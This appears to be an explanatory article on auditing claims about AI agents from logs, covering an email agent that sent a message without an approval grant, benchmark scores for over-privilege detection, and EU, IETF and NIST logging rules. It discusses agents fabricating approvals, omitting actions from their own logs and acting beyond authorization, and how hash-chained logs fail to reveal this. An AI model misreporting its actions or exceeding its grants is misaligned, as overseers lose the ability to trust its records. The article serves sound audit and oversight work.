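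Suppose the gateway recorded every email but only the agent recorded the approvals. The records would look the same whether a person had approved each email or the agent had made up an approval. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent evidence of both the deliveries and the approvals.

Soundness allows no errors. Ordinary audits use samples and tolerate small mistakes, but Zhao and colleagues leave both out of their method. An agent's log can still be useful evidence when an auditor has other reasons to trust the team running the agent, but the log cannot settle the claim by itself.

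### Why one exception is enough

The proofs rely on three assumptions. First, the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their own records, but they never log an action that the agent did not take. Second, the gateway and the authorization server are outside that team's control and accurately record what passes through them. Third, when the server records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

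Under these assumptions, the 6 March email disproves the claim if the grant log is complete, because the agent sent it and no grant covered it. The claim is about every email, so it is false even if thousands of other emails complied. Supporting the claim is harder because the evidence must rule out every violation, including any that the agent never logged.

These assumptions can fail. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's saved trajectories included steps taken by the grader rather than the agent. This matters less for the 6 March email because the gateway separately recorded a delivery with the same hash.

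A more serious problem is that the firm runs all three systems. The model treats the gateway as independent because another team controls it. That separation may satisfy the firm's management, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it, perhaps from a separate mail company.

The verdict also doesn't show how common violations are. A firm that missed one approval in 10,000 emails gets the same "contradicted" verdict as a firm that never sought approval, so a buyer should ask for the number of violations.

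Zhao and colleagues did not test the method on real deployments. They suggest planting known violations in a set of records, then deleting fields, entries or the independent log and re-signing the shortened log. Researchers could then measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long each check takes. The proofs do not depend on such a test, but it would show how useful the method is in practice. If most real claims turned out to be undecidable, audits would mainly produce lists of records to keep in future.

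### "Every action is logged" and "our logs are tamper-proof"

To check the claim that every external action is logged, an auditor needs an independent record that no such action can bypass. The auditor then compares the log with that record, as in the Hearsay experiment, to find actions missing from the log and log entries for actions that never happened.

An agent can log everything and still break the rules, as the 6 March email shows. If the agent sent the unexplained fourth email, the claim that it logs every action is false, even if someone approved that email.

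A perfect match would still cover only the routes that the gateway monitors. If the agent uploaded a file to a website, the mail gateway would not record it. The firm could reasonably claim that the agent logs every external email, but it would need other independent records to claim the same for every action.

A claim that logs are complete and tamper-proof requires separate checks. The hash chain is weak evidence in this case because nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint. Even with an outside checkpoint, an auditor could at most show from the log that later changes would be detectable (tamper-evident), not that they would be impossible (tamper-proof).

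A signed, tamper-evident log prevents anyone from changing entries unnoticed, but on its own it can't show whether the agent left out an email. In the four-step argument, the agent signs the same two entries whether or not it sent the third email, so the signatures and any checkpoint are valid either way. The false logs in the Hearsay experiment also passed their hash-chain checks.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026), which relies on Zhao and colleagues' result, requires certain decision records to state what they do not establish. The firm could add a similar note to its log, stating that the signature covers three emails but does not show that the agent sent only three.

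### A benchmark score of 0.654

The same method applies to benchmark scores. The firm's agent needed to email only one address but could email any, and a vendor might sell a tool that detects such excessive permissions. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim "our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege", using part of their own benchmark, CatchBench. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.

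The benchmark reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a tool misses a problem or raises a false alarm:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of warnings that are correct and R is the share of real problems that the tool finds. The table compares a combination of five rules, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP, with a trivial method that flags every configuration.

| Source | Flag everything | Combined rules | Difference |
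|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 | +0.060 |
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | +0.257 |
| MCP | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| InjecAgent | 0.750 | 0.961 | +0.211 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| Synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | +0.079 |
| All sources pooled | 0.601 | 0.654 | +0.053 |

The pooled score of 0.654 combines scores that range from 0.411 to 0.961. Much of the variation comes from how common excessive permissions are in each source. Flagging every configuration finds all the real problems, so recall (R) is 1 and precision (P) equals p, the share of configurations with excessive permissions. The score is then 2p/(1 + p), which implies that about 8% of the n8n configurations have the problem, compared with about 62% of the synthetic ones.

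The lowest score, 0.411 on n8n, is the largest improvement over the trivial method. The highest, 0.961 on InjecAgent, is weak evidence of skill, because a rule that uses only the order of the declarations scores 1.000 there. On MCP and SWE-agent, the combined rules do no better than flagging everything.

The pooled figure also mixes different kinds of answer key. A language model decided the correct answers for CrewAI, n8n and MCP, while the creators used three other methods for the remaining sources.

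Zhao and colleagues' script reproduced the benchmark's output exactly. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show that the rules would find excessive permissions at another company. Readers could check a vendor's claim if it included the version tested and the score for each source alongside the trivial method's score.

### What Article 12 requires, and when

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These include the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results.

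For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, who should write them or how to test whether they are complete. An email agent may not count as high-risk, depending on its use.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the amendment entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

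More detailed logging standards are being drafted. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two that serve Article 12, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Neither was final in late September. Zhao and colleagues could not read either draft, so the standards may fill some of the gaps they found elsewhere.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it. A log of clicks on "confirm" is not evidence that they can do either. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss breakdowns in delegation and oversight between people and AI.

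### The IETF and NIST drafts

A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is directly relevant to the 6 March email. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Software that follows the draft must link each confirmation to a grant from the authorization server. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still unfinished and creates no legal duty.

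The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the tool, the requested action and the time. The list doesn't include details such as an email's recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still lack the information an auditor needs to apply P-7. Kasselman and colleagues leave each organisation to set the policy and the criteria for judging compliance.

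Individual authors have submitted other proposals to the IETF that no working group has adopted. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format with required fields, a hash chain and optional signatures. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes evidence records in independent custody, because operators can change the logs they control. Neither proposal would reveal an action that the operator left out of the records.

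NIST has not settled these questions either. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a voluntary draft that covers data sets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work, so it has no standard field for an approval step. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to link an agent's actions to human authorization. NIST's NCCoE has published a summary of the replies and is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

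Zhao and colleagues recommend that standards bodies ask each organisation to name a second writer for every type of consequential action and to routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's. They would limit the second record to the fields the decision rule needs, because a full copy of every email would create a privacy risk.
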